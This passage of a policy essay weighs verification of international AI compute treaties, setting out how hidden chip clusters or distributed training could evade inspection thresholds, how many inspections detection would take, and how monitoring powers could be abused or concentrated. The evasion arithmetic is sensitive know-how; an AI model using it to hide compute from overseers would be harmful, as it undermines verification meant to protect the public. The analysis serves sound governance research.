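According to the draft, the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but the political will does not exist and progress in AI would weaken it. Its technical sufficiency looks doubtful at the chosen thresholds. An owner could keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, and at the working rate these would complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so compliance with the lower limit would depend largely on owners' honesty. By Parshall's method, two hidden sites of that size could pass the upper limit of 10^24 within two years, and inspectors would need about 91,000 random visits a year for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The treaty would also provide for chip tracking, whistleblower protection and intelligence sharing, but its limits are low enough that small hidden sites, which are the hardest to find,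 could break them. Its ban on research would depend even more on human sources because, as Scher notes, such research needs relatively few chips.

Plan A requires less of its inspectors. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it assumes that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The remaining 1 per cent could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days if one operator had it all. A secret project that stays behind the open ones is tolerable if the agreement is meant to stop one country from gaining a decisive lead, but not if it is meant to stop anyone from building a model above a certain capability, which is the danger MIRI fears. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that members of its forecasting team had different intuitions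 about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Baker and colleagues take a middle position. They could outline a plausible answer to every way of cheating they identified, but they expect determined states to get around the technical layers until researchers have built and tested much of what those answers require. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence for rules about thousands of chips working for months, and they claim nothing about smaller scales, where opinions diverge again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* agrees that the gap in detection is growing, but argues that chip registers, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and intelligence could together close it. Parshall's work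 supports this more hopeful view for countries with an honest grid operator, but gives it little support elsewhere.

Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political, though technology also set limits, and they expect the same of AI. They also warn against planning for the worst case, which governments find hard to ignore when a technology could be very dangerous. A state that insists on certainty will reject an agreement that would catch three-quarters of cheats, and may end up with no agreement and an 18 per cent chance of noticing anything in time. The warning is less persuasive if one undetected model could do irreversible harm, because a regime that usually works might still miss that model. Politics and technology are also harder to separate than Panda and McKeon's argument implies. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying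 missiles widened the political options at the end of the Cold War and helped make the INF Treaty possible.

### Abuse and concentrated power

A regime that could catch a hostile government could also harm people who have done nothing wrong. To look for cannabis growers, Sacramento's public electricity company gave the police lists of customers whose use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. A single 16-chip installation uses about seven times as much electricity, so the limit in a search for AI chips could be high enough to exclude nearly all homes. Parshall expects such searches to concentrate on commercial meters, which also have weaker legal protection in the United States. But once a government has detailed readings from millions of businesses, it can search those readings for other things.

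MIRI's proposal for international control would start with a two-member Executive Council, which would decide which models the rest of the world could build. Other countries might join under pressure from sanctions and export controls, with little say over the rules. Gathering the chips into a few monitored buildings makes them easier to inspect, and *How to Catch a GPU* counts it as an advantage that an operator could cut the power to a whole building from one place. But whoever controlled the power supply could also threaten a country's hospitals and banks if they depended on the chips inside.

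Plan A avoids a single global regulator by leaving each country to regulate its own companies while the others verify the results. Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to very large amounts of computing, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any order that disables chips. In a weaker version, the verifier could not disable chips. Chips would need regular licences to keep running, which the inspected country would issue while the verifier watched. The verifier would learn which chips were in use, but would have to persuade other governments to act if it wanted any switched off.
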